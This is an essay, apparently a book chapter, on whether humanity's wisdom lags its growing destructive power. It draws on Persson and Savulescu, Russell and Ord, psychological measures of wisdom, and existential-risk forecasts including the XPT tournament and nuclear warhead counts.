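Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, the philosophers who want to alter human biology, start from the same point as Wilson. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about their family and friends and about the near future, and they feel far more responsible for harm they do directly than for harm they allow or cause together with millions of others. Climate change is the best example. One person's emissions make no noticeable difference, most of the victims are strangers or not yet born, and voters punish politicians who ask for sacrifices. *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It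 Is Claimed To Be Desirable* (Andersson 2014) notes that Persson and Savulescu count even liberal democracies among the things that could ruin humanity.

Their central premise is that harming people is easier than benefiting them. Someone who drives into a crowd can kill a dozen people in a minute, but hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save that many so quickly. A killer needs to destroy only one of the many things that keep a healthy person alive, while a rescuer has to find someone in mortal danger and fix whatever has gone wrong. So as science adds to what individuals can do, the damage one person can cause grows faster than the good that person can do. In a reply to a critic, Persson and Savulescu wrote that this makes cognitive enhancement, the use of technology to make people cleverer, a source of acute problems too.

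Suppose that a million people could each build a weapon capable of ending civilization, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. If everyone were half as likely to use it, the chance would still be 39 per cent. For it to fall to 1 per cent, each person would have to be about a hundred times less likely to use the weapon.

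The premise is convincing for sudden acts by one person but weaker for slow work by many people. The campaign that eradicated smallpox, for example, saved more lives than any killer has taken.

Persson and Savulescu propose moral enhancement, the use of drugs, genetic selection or genetic engineering to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They want to prevent what they call Ultimate Harm, an event that would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, and they think moral education alone is probably insufficient. No such treatment has been proven. Discussions often mention the hormone oxytocin, which was linked with greater trust in one experiment, but trust is an improvement only when other people deserve it. A drug that made the average person kinder would also achieve little unless it reached the rare people who would use a weapon capable of such harm. They are the least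 likely to take it, so it would probably have to be compulsory.

The bioethicist John Harris objected that such treatments threaten freedom. He drew on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings strong enough to stand but free to fall. Harris argued that doing right is a virtue only in someone who could have done wrong, so a treatment that removed the ability to do wrong would also remove virtue. He also argued in *Moral enhancement and freedom* (Harris, 2011) that the only reliable methods of moral improvement, now or in the foreseeable future, are those that people have used for millennia, such as education and parental supervision.

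Persson and Savulescu argue in *Enharrisment* (2016), a later reply to Harris, that moral enhancement need not undermine freedom. Someone who finds cruelty repugnant can still choose to be cruel, whether the feeling came from a good upbringing or from a pill. They contrast this with the God Machine, an imaginary device that steps in whenever a person is about to do something gravely wrong. The device would take away freedom, so they do not count it as moral enhancement, but they say it might still be justified because freedom has to be weighed against other values such as well-being.

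Persson and Savulescu's fear of Ultimate Harm gives them a reason to favour the God Machine. A treatment that leaves a million people free to commit mass murder also leaves some chance that one of them will. If the aim is to make Ultimate Harm nearly impossible, it is hard to see how they could stop at strengthening people's motives.

Andersson's title states a further objection, that moral enhancement will fail for the very reason it is supposed to be desirable. Voters too short-sighted to accept a fuel tax for the sake of their great-grandchildren seem unlikely to accept a drug for the same purpose. Russell's injection of benevolence had the same circularity.

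### Whether better institutions are enough

These diagnoses cannot all be right, because some rule out the remedies that others recommend. If emotions are fixed, as Wilson's remark suggests, better institutions are the only remedy left. But if institutions only reflect the character of the people who run them and vote for them, as Persson and Savulescu come close to saying about democracies, reforming them will reproduce the same faults.

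Workers' compensation gives some evidence that institutions do more than express character. In a group of American iron and steel plants, the frequency of accidents fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, when most states passed their compensation laws. Ogburn warned that the laws were not the only cause, but they made accidents expensive, which gave employers a reason to prevent them regardless of their character. It took decades to win enough support to pass the laws, but it did not take a change in human nature.

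The lesson applies best to dangers to which many people each contribute a little, such as pollution, where a law or a price can change most people's behaviour and a few cheats do little damage. It applies poorly to a weapon that one person could build in secret, because the institution has to stop everyone, every time, and the character of the worst few matters a great deal. It is harder still to apply to relations between countries, because nobody could impose the Baruch Plan on the Soviet Union as a state legislature could impose compensation on unwilling employers.

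## What it means for a civilization to be wise, and whether it can be measured

Compensation laws made American steelworks safer without making their owners better people. Whether the laws also made American society wiser depends on what wisdom is, and writers on the wisdom gap seldom define it. In his 1950s essay *Knowledge and Wisdom*, Russell wrote that most people would agree that knowledge has grown enormously and wisdom has not kept pace, but that they stop agreeing when anyone tries to define wisdom.

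### Russell, Ord and Maxwell on wisdom

Among the factors that contribute to wisdom, Russell put first a sense of proportion, the ability to consider all the important factors in a problem and give each its due weight. He thought specialists find this hard because their work takes up all their attention. He gave the examples of a medical researcher who cuts infant deaths in Asia and Africa and unintentionally makes food scarce there, and a physicist who studies the atom out of curiosity and gives "powerful lunatics" the means of destroying the human race.

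Bertrand Russell didn't think a broad view was enough for wisdom, because someone can survey the whole of history and still draw a narrow lesson from it. He accused Hegel of doing so by treating Germany as the standard-bearer of progress since the year 400. Russell thought wisdom also needs some awareness of the ends of human life, and he found its essence in freedom from "the tyranny of the here and now". An infant notices only its own hunger and discomfort. As it grows up, it comes to care about things further away in space and time, and a person who keeps moving in that direction grows wiser. Russell added that nobody can become completely impartial, and that anyone who did would hardly be able to stay alive.

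Russell's medical example shows how hard it is to judge anyone's sense of proportion. The world's population has roughly tripled since he wrote, but food production has grown even faster, so saving infants did not cause the general food shortage he expected. He tried to weigh all the important factors but did not account for advances in plant breeding.

Ord applies much the same idea to humanity as a whole. In his talk, he compared a four-year election cycle to four hours in one person's life. On that scale, a politician considered visionary for thinking three elections ahead is planning half a day ahead. Ord's civilizational virtues of prudence and patience are roughly Russell's freedom from the here and now, applied to a species. But Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, points out that philosophers traditionally used "prudence" for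 the ability to govern oneself by reason, whereas Ord mostly means caution about one's own survival. Ord also leaves open whether civilizational virtues matter morally in themselves or are only a convenient way to diagnose weaknesses, but the wisdom gap argument requires only that they be useful for diagnosis.

Nicholas Maxwell, a philosopher at University College London, blames universities for the wisdom gap. He has argued since *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (1984) that they practise "knowledge-inquiry", the pursuit of knowledge and technical know-how for their own sake or for later use. In *Do We Need an Academic Revolution to Create a Wiser World?* (2018), he calls instead for "wisdom-inquiry", in which academics would start from people's problems of living, including global ones, and propose and criticize solutions. In a passage that Iredale quotes, he blames nearly all current global problems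 on successful science cut off from wisdom. He also complains that academic philosophers have ignored his argument for almost fifty years.

His remedy helps when nobody has worked out what to do. But the group behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report did almost exactly what he recommends when it designed a way to keep uranium out of bombs. Its plan failed because the two governments that mattered did not trust each other, which better universities would not have changed.

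### Knowledge, intelligence, goodness and coordination

Civilizational wisdom overlaps with several other things that a society could have without being wise.

Wisdom is easiest to distinguish from knowledge. In *Education for a Difficult World* (1953), Russell wrote that people can learn from science how to exterminate the human race or how to make everyone prosperous, but not which is more desirable. Lack of knowledge isn't the same as folly. The chemists who introduced CFCs in the 1920s could not have known that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. But a society that released thousands of new chemicals without testing them would be foolish, because it could have found out whether they were harmful.

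Psychologists separate wisdom from intelligence by the kind of problem involved. A chess puzzle has fixed rules and a definite answer, so reasoning power helps a great deal. Most human problems involve incomplete information, unclear goals and people who want different things. In *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018) call such problems ill-structured and argue that they also require skills such as recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and balancing competing interests.

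Goodness is harder to separate from wisdom. In a review of how psychologists measure wisdom, Ardelt (2023) reports that people of good moral character tend to score higher on many of the measures. A good person can still be unwise, though. For example, a kind ruler who disarms without checking whether a hostile neighbour has done the same may get his people conquered. But if wisdom includes choosing good ends, nobody can be both wise and thoroughly wicked.

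Ord counts coordination as part of wisdom, but it deserves separate attention because it has a different remedy. People who agree on what to do but don't trust each other to do it need treaties and inspectors. These don't correct bad goals, and may help people achieve them.

### Wise rulers in an arms race

Russell imagined two men, Mr A and Mr B, whose hatred of each other is destroying them both. A patient friend might persuade each that the other is no more wicked than most people, and Russell would count that as a fragment of wisdom. A small model shows why two wise rulers might still start an arms race.

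Suppose each of two countries can build a weapon or refrain. If both refrain, each gets 3. If both build, each gets 1, because they are poorer and in more danger. If one builds alone, it gets 4 and oppresses the other, which gets −3. A ruler who cares only about his own country will build no matter what the other does, since 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than −3.

Suppose both rulers were as impartial as Russell could wish, so that each added up the results for both peoples. If the other side refrains, refraining is worth 6 and building is worth 1. If the other side builds, refraining is worth 1 and building is worth 2. On these numbers, each ruler now prefers to refrain, but only if the chance that the other will refrain is greater than one in six. That chance would have to be higher if the victor would be more brutal.

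So wisdom in the rulers helps a great deal, because it turns a conflict of interests into a problem of trust, which inspection can solve. But two wise rulers with no means of inspection may still race if each suspects that the other is a fanatic. They lack mutual trust, which is a property of the pair rather than of either ruler. Sandberg similarly says that the present system of states may not have enough collective agency to show virtues such as prudence.

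### A well-coordinated tyranny

A world government could end arms races by force. Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-maker at the top a "singleton". Sandberg accepts that a singleton might be very good at reducing risk and still be "a profoundly unvirtuous state". He makes a similar point about peace, which a totalitarian state can impose for bad reasons.

Ord's definition of existential risk leads to the same conclusion, since he counts a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. He describes how a tyranny could become permanent in stages. A regime that lasted twenty years might have time to put surveillance into every room. AI that watched the recordings might then keep it in power for another hundred years, long enough to develop better means of control. Such a regime would be patient, well coordinated and careful about asteroids, but it would still be unwise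 because its ends are bad.

Russell's views fit poorly with a definition of wisdom as only coordination and foresight. He wrote in 1953 that a dictatorship of scientists would soon become horrible, but in *Icarus* he had expected a world government to arise by conquest and thought it might improve with time. If wisdom required only coordination and foresight, he would have had no reason to worry about how the government came to power. If the definition also required good ends, a tyranny could not count as wise, but nobody could measure wisdom without first judging which ends are good.

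### A society too cautious to use a cure

The caution that looks wise to people who worry about extinction can lose more lives than it saves, if only people now alive are counted. For example, a vaccine might save a million lives a year, but developing it might carry a one-in-10,000 chance of releasing a germ that kills everyone. Ten years of extra safety work would remove the danger, but the delay would lead to ten million deaths. Going ahead at once would kill, on average, one ten-thousandth of the eight billion people now alive, or 800,000.

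If future people count too, the delay is right whenever extinction would mean the loss of more than 100 billion lives in all, and anyone who expects humanity to last as long as a typical species would estimate a much larger loss. Sandberg notes that a patient civilization may leave its living members worse off. The meaning of "wise" doesn't determine how much weight future people deserve, and careful people could reasonably disagree about this society.

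A society that gives up the vaccine permanently is easier to judge, because it stays exposed to natural diseases and gains little that a delay would not have given it. Sandberg therefore lists courage beside caution and describes a courageous civilization as one that manages risk in a well-adjusted way. Ord agrees that refusing technology would be a mistake, since he thinks humanity probably wouldn't reach 1 per cent of its potential without further technology.

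### How psychologists measure wisdom in individuals

The best-known test is the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which the psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues developed. They treated wisdom as a kind of expertise about how to live. A researcher describes a difficult situation in the life of an imaginary person, and the participant thinks aloud about it. In one task, a person looks back and realizes that they have not achieved what they once wanted to, and the participant says what that person could consider and do. Trained raters then mark the transcript on five criteria:

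- knowledge of facts about human life
- knowledge of ways to deal with its problems
- attention to a person's circumstances and stage of life
- acceptance that people's values differ
- recognition and handling of uncertainty

For *How to measure wisdom* (2013), Glück, König and colleagues used newspapers and radio in the Austrian province of Carinthia to ask the public to nominate wise people. Of the 82 nominees, 47 took part, and the researchers compared their scores on the Berlin wisdom measure with those of 47 people of similar age and the same mix of sexes. The nominees averaged 3.17 on a seven-point scale and the others 2.62, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers allowed for education and vocabulary. Correlations between pairs of raters were only moderate, ranging from 0.47 to 0.72 depending on the criterion.

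The Berlin scores had no significant correlation with tests of reasoning or vocabulary, which supports the idea that wisdom differs from intelligence. They did not correlate with empathy either, which is a problem for anyone who thinks, as Russell did, that wide knowledge with narrow feelings is not wisdom. The test may also give high scores to people who can talk sensibly about a stranger's life but manage their own badly.

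Other psychologists use questionnaires in which people describe themselves, but wise people are unlikely to call themselves wise. Glück and colleagues gave three such questionnaires to the nominees and to 123 other people. The Berlin scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at only 0.23 to 0.30. There was little sign of a strong common factor behind all four measures, so someone who scores high on one may score only average on another.

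Brienza and colleagues developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, with a total of 4,463 participants, to reduce self-flattery. Participants recall a recent conflict with a friend or workmate and answer questions about where and how it happened. They then rate how much they did each of 21 things, such as trying to see the other person's point of view, looking for a compromise or imagining how an outsider would see the dispute. The scale's internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to its items correlate, was above 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Unlike scores on the general questionnaires, its scores showed little relation to self-deception or the wish to make a good impression.

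The scores are less consistent over time. When 290 people repeated the exercise at least two years later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.48, so the first set accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the second. Some of this instability may be real, because people reason more wisely about some conflicts than others. Participants scored higher when they recalled quarrels with friends than with colleagues. Most of them were American adults recruited online or Canadian students, so the results may not hold elsewhere. The scale also correlates weakly with rival measures, at 0.19 to 0.39 according to *Awe and Wise Reasoning*.

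More recent work makes it doubtful that wisdom is a single quantity that could be plotted as one curve. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom Reconsidered*, followed 499 North American adults for a year and repeatedly asked them how they had reasoned about bad experiences. A model that treated habits such as intellectual humility and openness to other perspectives as separate but connected fitted the answers better than one that treated them as expressions of a single underlying trait. The habits were also less stable than personality.

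### Why an average does not give the wisdom of a society

Researchers have used the scale to compare whole populations. *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* is one example, and its title gives its main finding. But even a perfectly accurate score of this kind would describe only how people handle quarrels with friends and colleagues. When they developed the scale, Brienza and colleagues also tried it on a conflict between groups, having 240 people read about the Crimean crisis in March 2014 and describe how they reasoned about it. This is closer to public affairs, but the participants were observers whose conclusions had no consequences.

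An average also gives everyone the same weight, but in October 1962 the judgement of three officers on one submarine mattered much more than the average wisdom of three billion people. Averages hide the worst cases too, and Persson and Savulescu worry about a danger from the worst few people.

A society can also be wiser or more foolish than its members. Summativist philosophers think a group has a virtue if most of its members have it. Sandberg traces a version of this view to Plato, who thought a state was wise because its ruling class was wise, but Sandberg finds the strict version weak. A trained crew can navigate a large warship that nobody could navigate alone. Individual scientists are biased and attached to their theories, yet over time their rivals' criticism weeds out many of the mistakes. In the arms race, the two rulers can be individually wise and still produce an outcome that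 neither wants.

Smith and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a smaller scale, between the patterns that distinguished one person from another and the patterns within the same person over time. If findings about people in general can mislead us about a single person, we have even less reason to expect them to hold for a civilization.

### Proxies for whole societies

It may be better to look at how societies behave than at individuals. The available measures each capture something about wisdom, but not enough.

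The World Bank publishes the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine many surveys and expert assessments into six scores for each country, on matters such as corruption, the rule of law and the effectiveness of government. For most of the indicators' history, the Bank rescaled the scores so that the world average was always zero. Those scores can show how countries changed relative to each other, but not whether humanity as a whole has become wiser. Effective government also adds to a country's power, because running a nuclear weapons programme, for example, requires competent administrators.

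More specific indices also have problems. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics and put the United States first and Britain second. Within months both were suffering far more Covid-19 deaths per person than many countries lower on the list. Analysts who later corrected for age and unreported deaths found that the scores matched outcomes better than they had first seemed to. Still, the index mostly measured countries' capabilities, and much also depended on their leaders' decisions.

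Forecasting accuracy at least has a clear measure. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran a large team of volunteers in tournaments that an American intelligence agency began funding in 2011. The organizers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The best forecasters tended to stay good from year to year, so the score measured a real skill.

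That skill is hard to measure for existential risks. Suppose one forecaster says every year that there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone, and another says there is no chance. The second forecaster gets the better score in every year that anyone survives to calculate it. A society that rewarded its advisers this way would teach them to be complacent about the dangers that matter most. Good forecasts also help only if decision-makers heed them. The Franck Report accurately estimated when other countries would catch up, but the American government went ahead with a surprise attack.

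The time a society takes to respond to a known hazard is closer to what people mean by a lag. For example, thirteen years passed between the first scientific warning about CFCs in 1974 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. But somebody has to decide when the hazard became known, and Ogburn's difficulties in dating the need for compensation laws show how much the measured lag can depend on that date. A measure based on speed alone would also count some unwise responses as successes. After a few soldiers at an American army base caught swine flu in early 1976, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people by December. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme when some of those vaccinated developed a form of paralysis.

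Spending on safety is easy to count and often small. In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had a smaller annual budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. But money is a crude guide to how much safety a society gets. Ord says that if you pick two health programmes in poor countries at random and fund them equally, one will on average do a hundred times as much good as the other, and safety programmes may vary as widely. It also isn't always clear which spending counts as safety. Missile defence protects the country that builds it, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit it because each feared what the other might do once protected.

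### Why survival is weak evidence of wisdom

Someone might set these measures aside and argue that humanity must have been wise enough, because it has had nuclear weapons since 1945 and has survived.

If "wise enough" means only that humanity survived, the argument is circular. Any civilization would count as wise until it destroyed itself, and wisdom could not explain why some survive and others don't. Explaining survival by wisdom requires evidence of wisdom other than survival itself. Sandberg similarly says that virtue in general requires good conduct to come from good motives and skill, not from chance.

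Even without the circularity, survival is weak evidence of wisdom. Ord puts the chance that humanity would have destroyed itself in the last century at about 1 per cent. If he is right, 99 out of 100 civilizations as foolish as ours would have survived it. A much wiser civilization, with a risk of only 0.1 per cent, would have survived 999 times out of 1,000. Our survival therefore raises the odds that we are the wise civilization rather than the foolish one by less than 1 per cent.

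Extinction poses a further problem because it leaves nobody to record it. Anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has always survived, whatever the odds were. Ord remarks that nobody can work out the probabilities by running the experiment a thousand times and losing a hundred Earths. The 2,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has survived are still good evidence about natural risks, because they can be checked against the record of other species, but nuclear weapons have existed for less than one century.

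Near misses are more informative because people survive to study them. They can find out whether a crisis ended well because the safeguards worked or because the right person happened to be there.

### The objection that the claim is too vague to test

This strengthens the objection that power and wisdom have no common scale. If nobody agrees on how to measure wisdom in one person, let alone in humanity, supporters of premise 2 can count every disaster as evidence for it and dismiss every success as luck.

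Despite this objection, things measured in different units can be mismatched. An engine's power and the grip of a car's brakes have no common unit, but an engineer can still say that the brakes are too weak for the engine. She compares the distance the car takes to stop from its top speed with the distance in which it ought to stop, both in metres.

The wisdom gap can work in the same way if people compare the wisdom each technology requires with the wisdom available. Russell's essay already contains this idea in its remark that "with every increase of knowledge and skill, wisdom becomes more necessary". In his interview with Fitch, Ord paired wisdom with humanity's "ability to protect itself", which is much easier to test than wisdom.

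Suppose a society has laboratories that work on dangerous germs, and decides that it can tolerate, on average, one escape per century that starts a pandemic. With ten laboratories, each must keep its risk to 1 in 1,000 a year, and with a hundred, to 1 in 10,000. If the number grows from ten to a hundred while better training and inspection cut the risk in each laboratory from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,000, each laboratory is three times as safe as before. But the society can now expect such an escape about every thirty years, more than three times the rate it decided it could tolerate.

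Required and available care are both annual probabilities here, so we can subtract one from the other. The society has become more careful, but its gap has widened, which is the pattern that defenders of premise 2 need to find. The claim would be refuted if the risk at each laboratory had fallen as fast as the number of laboratories rose. An honest tester has to fix the tolerable level in advance and look at hazards that people handled well along with the notorious ones.

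One drawback of this reply is that it replaces a single broad claim about humanity with a list of smaller ones, and the gap may be wide for some hazards and absent for others. The tolerable level of risk is a value judgement, so people who weigh future generations differently will get different gaps from the same facts. It's also hard to say what a technology requires before anyone understands it, and Ord worries most about technologies that are not yet understood.

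A sceptic can also object that an accident rate measures safety rather than wisdom. That is partly true. Such a test covers foresight and the ability to act together, but not whether a society has chosen good ends. The tyranny with a camera in every room could run its laboratories without accidents and pass. Whether those ends have improved is a question about moral progress, which needs different evidence.

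## How far human-made catastrophic risk has grown

Premise 1 is the claim that humanity's power to destroy has grown fast, which is easily confused with the claim that catastrophe has become more likely. Airlines carry far more passengers than they did in 1970 and have far fewer fatal crashes, so more powerful machinery does not always mean more danger. Researchers can count warheads and the governments that own them, but human extinction has never happened, so any probability they give for it has to come from indirect evidence or judgement.

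### What 2,000 centuries of survival rule out

The evidence is best for natural risks because humanity has a long record of surviving them. Ord argued that if natural risk were as high as 1 per cent a century, *Homo sapiens* would almost certainly not have lasted this long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated how far below 1 per cent the risk must be.

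"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes that the risk of natural extinction is the same every year. If the annual rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million, so the paper rules out anything higher. At 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century, the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, makes this second limit ten times stricter, at about 1 in 8,700 per century.

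Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, which might make the past look safer than it was. To test for this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that early humans needed some further development, such as language or writing, before they could study their own history. If natural disasters wiped out such species after a thousand years on average, and the development usually took a million years, few species would achieve it. Nearly all of those would have done so within a few thousand years, because the slower ones would have died out. Their history would therefore be short, whereas ours is long. In the simplest version of the model, the bias could not raise the limits by more than a factor of two. The bias could be severe if the development took a fixed time without any element of chance, but the researchers thought this implausible because chance plays a part in nearly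 every biological and cultural process.

The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since prehistory. A virus that jumps from an animal to a person is natural, but aeroplanes can now carry it around the world in a day.

The survival record for nuclear weapons covers only the 81 years since 1945. The chance of surviving that long, e^(−81μ), falls to one in ten only when the annual risk μ reaches about 1 in 35. The standard that gave the limit of 1 in 87,000 for natural risks therefore cannot exclude a nuclear extinction risk of 1 in 36 a year, which would make extinction within a century more than 90 per cent likely. Few people think the risk is anywhere near that high, but they have to base that view on something other than the survival record.

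### Putting numbers on the new dangers

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guesses of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years. They were about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes, 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's. Including other and unforeseen dangers, his total was about 1 in 6.

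Engineered pandemics and AI account for four-fifths of Ord's total of 1 in 6. The nuclear and climate figures alone give about 1 in 500, which is far lower but still 20 times the natural risk. Ord put the risk over the last century at about 1 per cent, when nuclear war was the main danger. On his numbers, nuclear weapons threaten humanity's survival less than they used to, and the rise to 1 in 6 depends mostly on technologies that are still at an early stage. Someone could therefore agree that a new kind of danger began in 1945 and still reject the 1 in 6 estimate.

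In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord described the direction in which risks had changed but gave no new figures. He had rounded his original estimates, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and thought none had changed by that much. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because emissions were heading well below the worst path scientists had modelled. Scientists had also become more certain about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The UN's climate panel had long said that doubling the concentration would probably cause between 1.5 and 4.5°C of warming, and it had narrowed this range to between 2.5 and 4°C.

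Estimates of climate risk can fall because lower emissions have made the world safer, or because better knowledge of the climate shows that the world was safer all along. Ord drew this distinction, which also applies to estimates that rise. Nuclear war looked worse after scientists recognized the danger of nuclear winter in 1983, but the weapons that could cause a nuclear winter had existed for decades.

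Ord thought nuclear risk had increased because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the American and Russian arsenals seemed likely to grow again. His original nuclear estimate was low partly because he knew of no established scientific route from a war with existing arsenals to human extinction, and larger arsenals could weaken that reason. He thought the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed.

Ord asked readers of his book not to treat his figures as objective or precise, since he meant them to show only the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes this caveat but raises the concern that people will anchor on the numbers anyway.

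### A tournament of forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests such as Tetlock's. The other 80 were experts on existential risk in general or on a particular danger such as AI or biological weapons. Participants made their own forecasts, joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts.

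Because the organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they rewarded people on distant questions for correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. People who know what others think may also know more about the future, but the method doesn't guarantee it. The participants with the best scores gave lower estimates of risk. One possible reason is that superforecasters are a small social group who already knew one another's views.

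According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 9 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, put the superforecasters' figures in a table with Ord's and with the experts' figures for their own fields.

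| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe in about 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Experts: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

Ord's estimates cover the period to 2120 and include outcomes such as permanent tyranny, so they should be somewhat higher than the others. These differences can't explain why his estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters'.

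The experts thought a catastrophe about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction six times as likely. Extinction is much harder to cause because, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, it would require killing virtually everyone in all the environments where people live. The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

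The experts may not be typical of their fields, partly because the organizers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, members of a movement in which concern about extinction is common. Only seven experts on biological risk answered the final survey, so the 1 per cent estimate for engineered pathogens comes from very few people.

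In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams explains that the biological forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. The experts thought extinction from engineered pathogens a hundred times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups' forecasts of events that might lead to it were much closer. The median expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that killed at least 1,000 people by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68. For biological attacks that killed more than 100,000, the experts' median was zero, below the superforecasters'. Williams suggests that one or both groups may have failed to connect their overall estimates with the specific routes to extinction. The experts may also have had in mind a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

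Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought the participants had behaved more like people looking for evidence of what they already believed than like people weighing clues.

The wording of a question can matter more than the arguments. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in the full report. People who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, estimated extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The effect on superforecasters is probably smaller because they are more used to probabilities, but an effect a thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

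### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the answers to the 38 of its 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of AI systems, the superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

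This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because some of them doubted that advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Because a sixfold gap remained, most of the disagreement is about what such systems would do, which a mathematics contest can't settle.

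Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk, so the results so far don't show whose estimate for 2100 deserves more trust.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about technology to limit climate change. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Participants also underestimated progress in a technology that many of them feared. Together, these errors fit the wisdom gap argument, though a handful of questions can't establish it.

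The tournament's two groups came closest to agreeing about nuclear war, but other forecasters have also found it hard to forecast. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes extraordinary uncertainty about the risk of escalation. It attributes this mainly to deep disagreements about how a crisis would escalate and, to a lesser extent, about whether anyone could control a war after the first nuclear strike.

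### Warheads, DNA and the Doomsday Clock

Measured by the number of nuclear warheads, humanity's power to destroy peaked in 1986, when the world had about 70,000. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, put the total at about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of more than four-fifths.

The fall in warhead numbers matters less than it seems to because, as Brodie argued, bombs beyond the number needed to wreck an enemy add little. The fall may also be nearly over. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they have already retired. In its 2025 yearbook, SIPRI estimated that there were 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 9,614 of them in military stockpiles and available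 for use (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). A year later, its estimate of the total was 54 lower, but its estimate of the stockpiles had risen by 131 to 9,745. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles.

Nuclear weapons have also spread from one country in 1945 to nine now, although the United States and Russia still hold about 86 per cent of them.

The clearest change in biology is in cost. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The price of making DNA to order has also fallen, from more than a dollar per chemical letter in the early 2000s to less than ten cents.

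These prices are a better guide to how many people can use the technology than to how dangerous it is. Cheap sequencing greatly helps defenders, because a laboratory that reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample can find a previously unknown virus. Cheap synthesis would be more useful to someone making a weapon, but cost isn't the only obstacle. Most teams in the tournament expected technology to increase how many people could create a dangerous pathogen. But according to Williams, they disagreed about how hard it is to make one that is both deadly and contagious enough, and many doubted that a government would want a weapon it couldn't aim.

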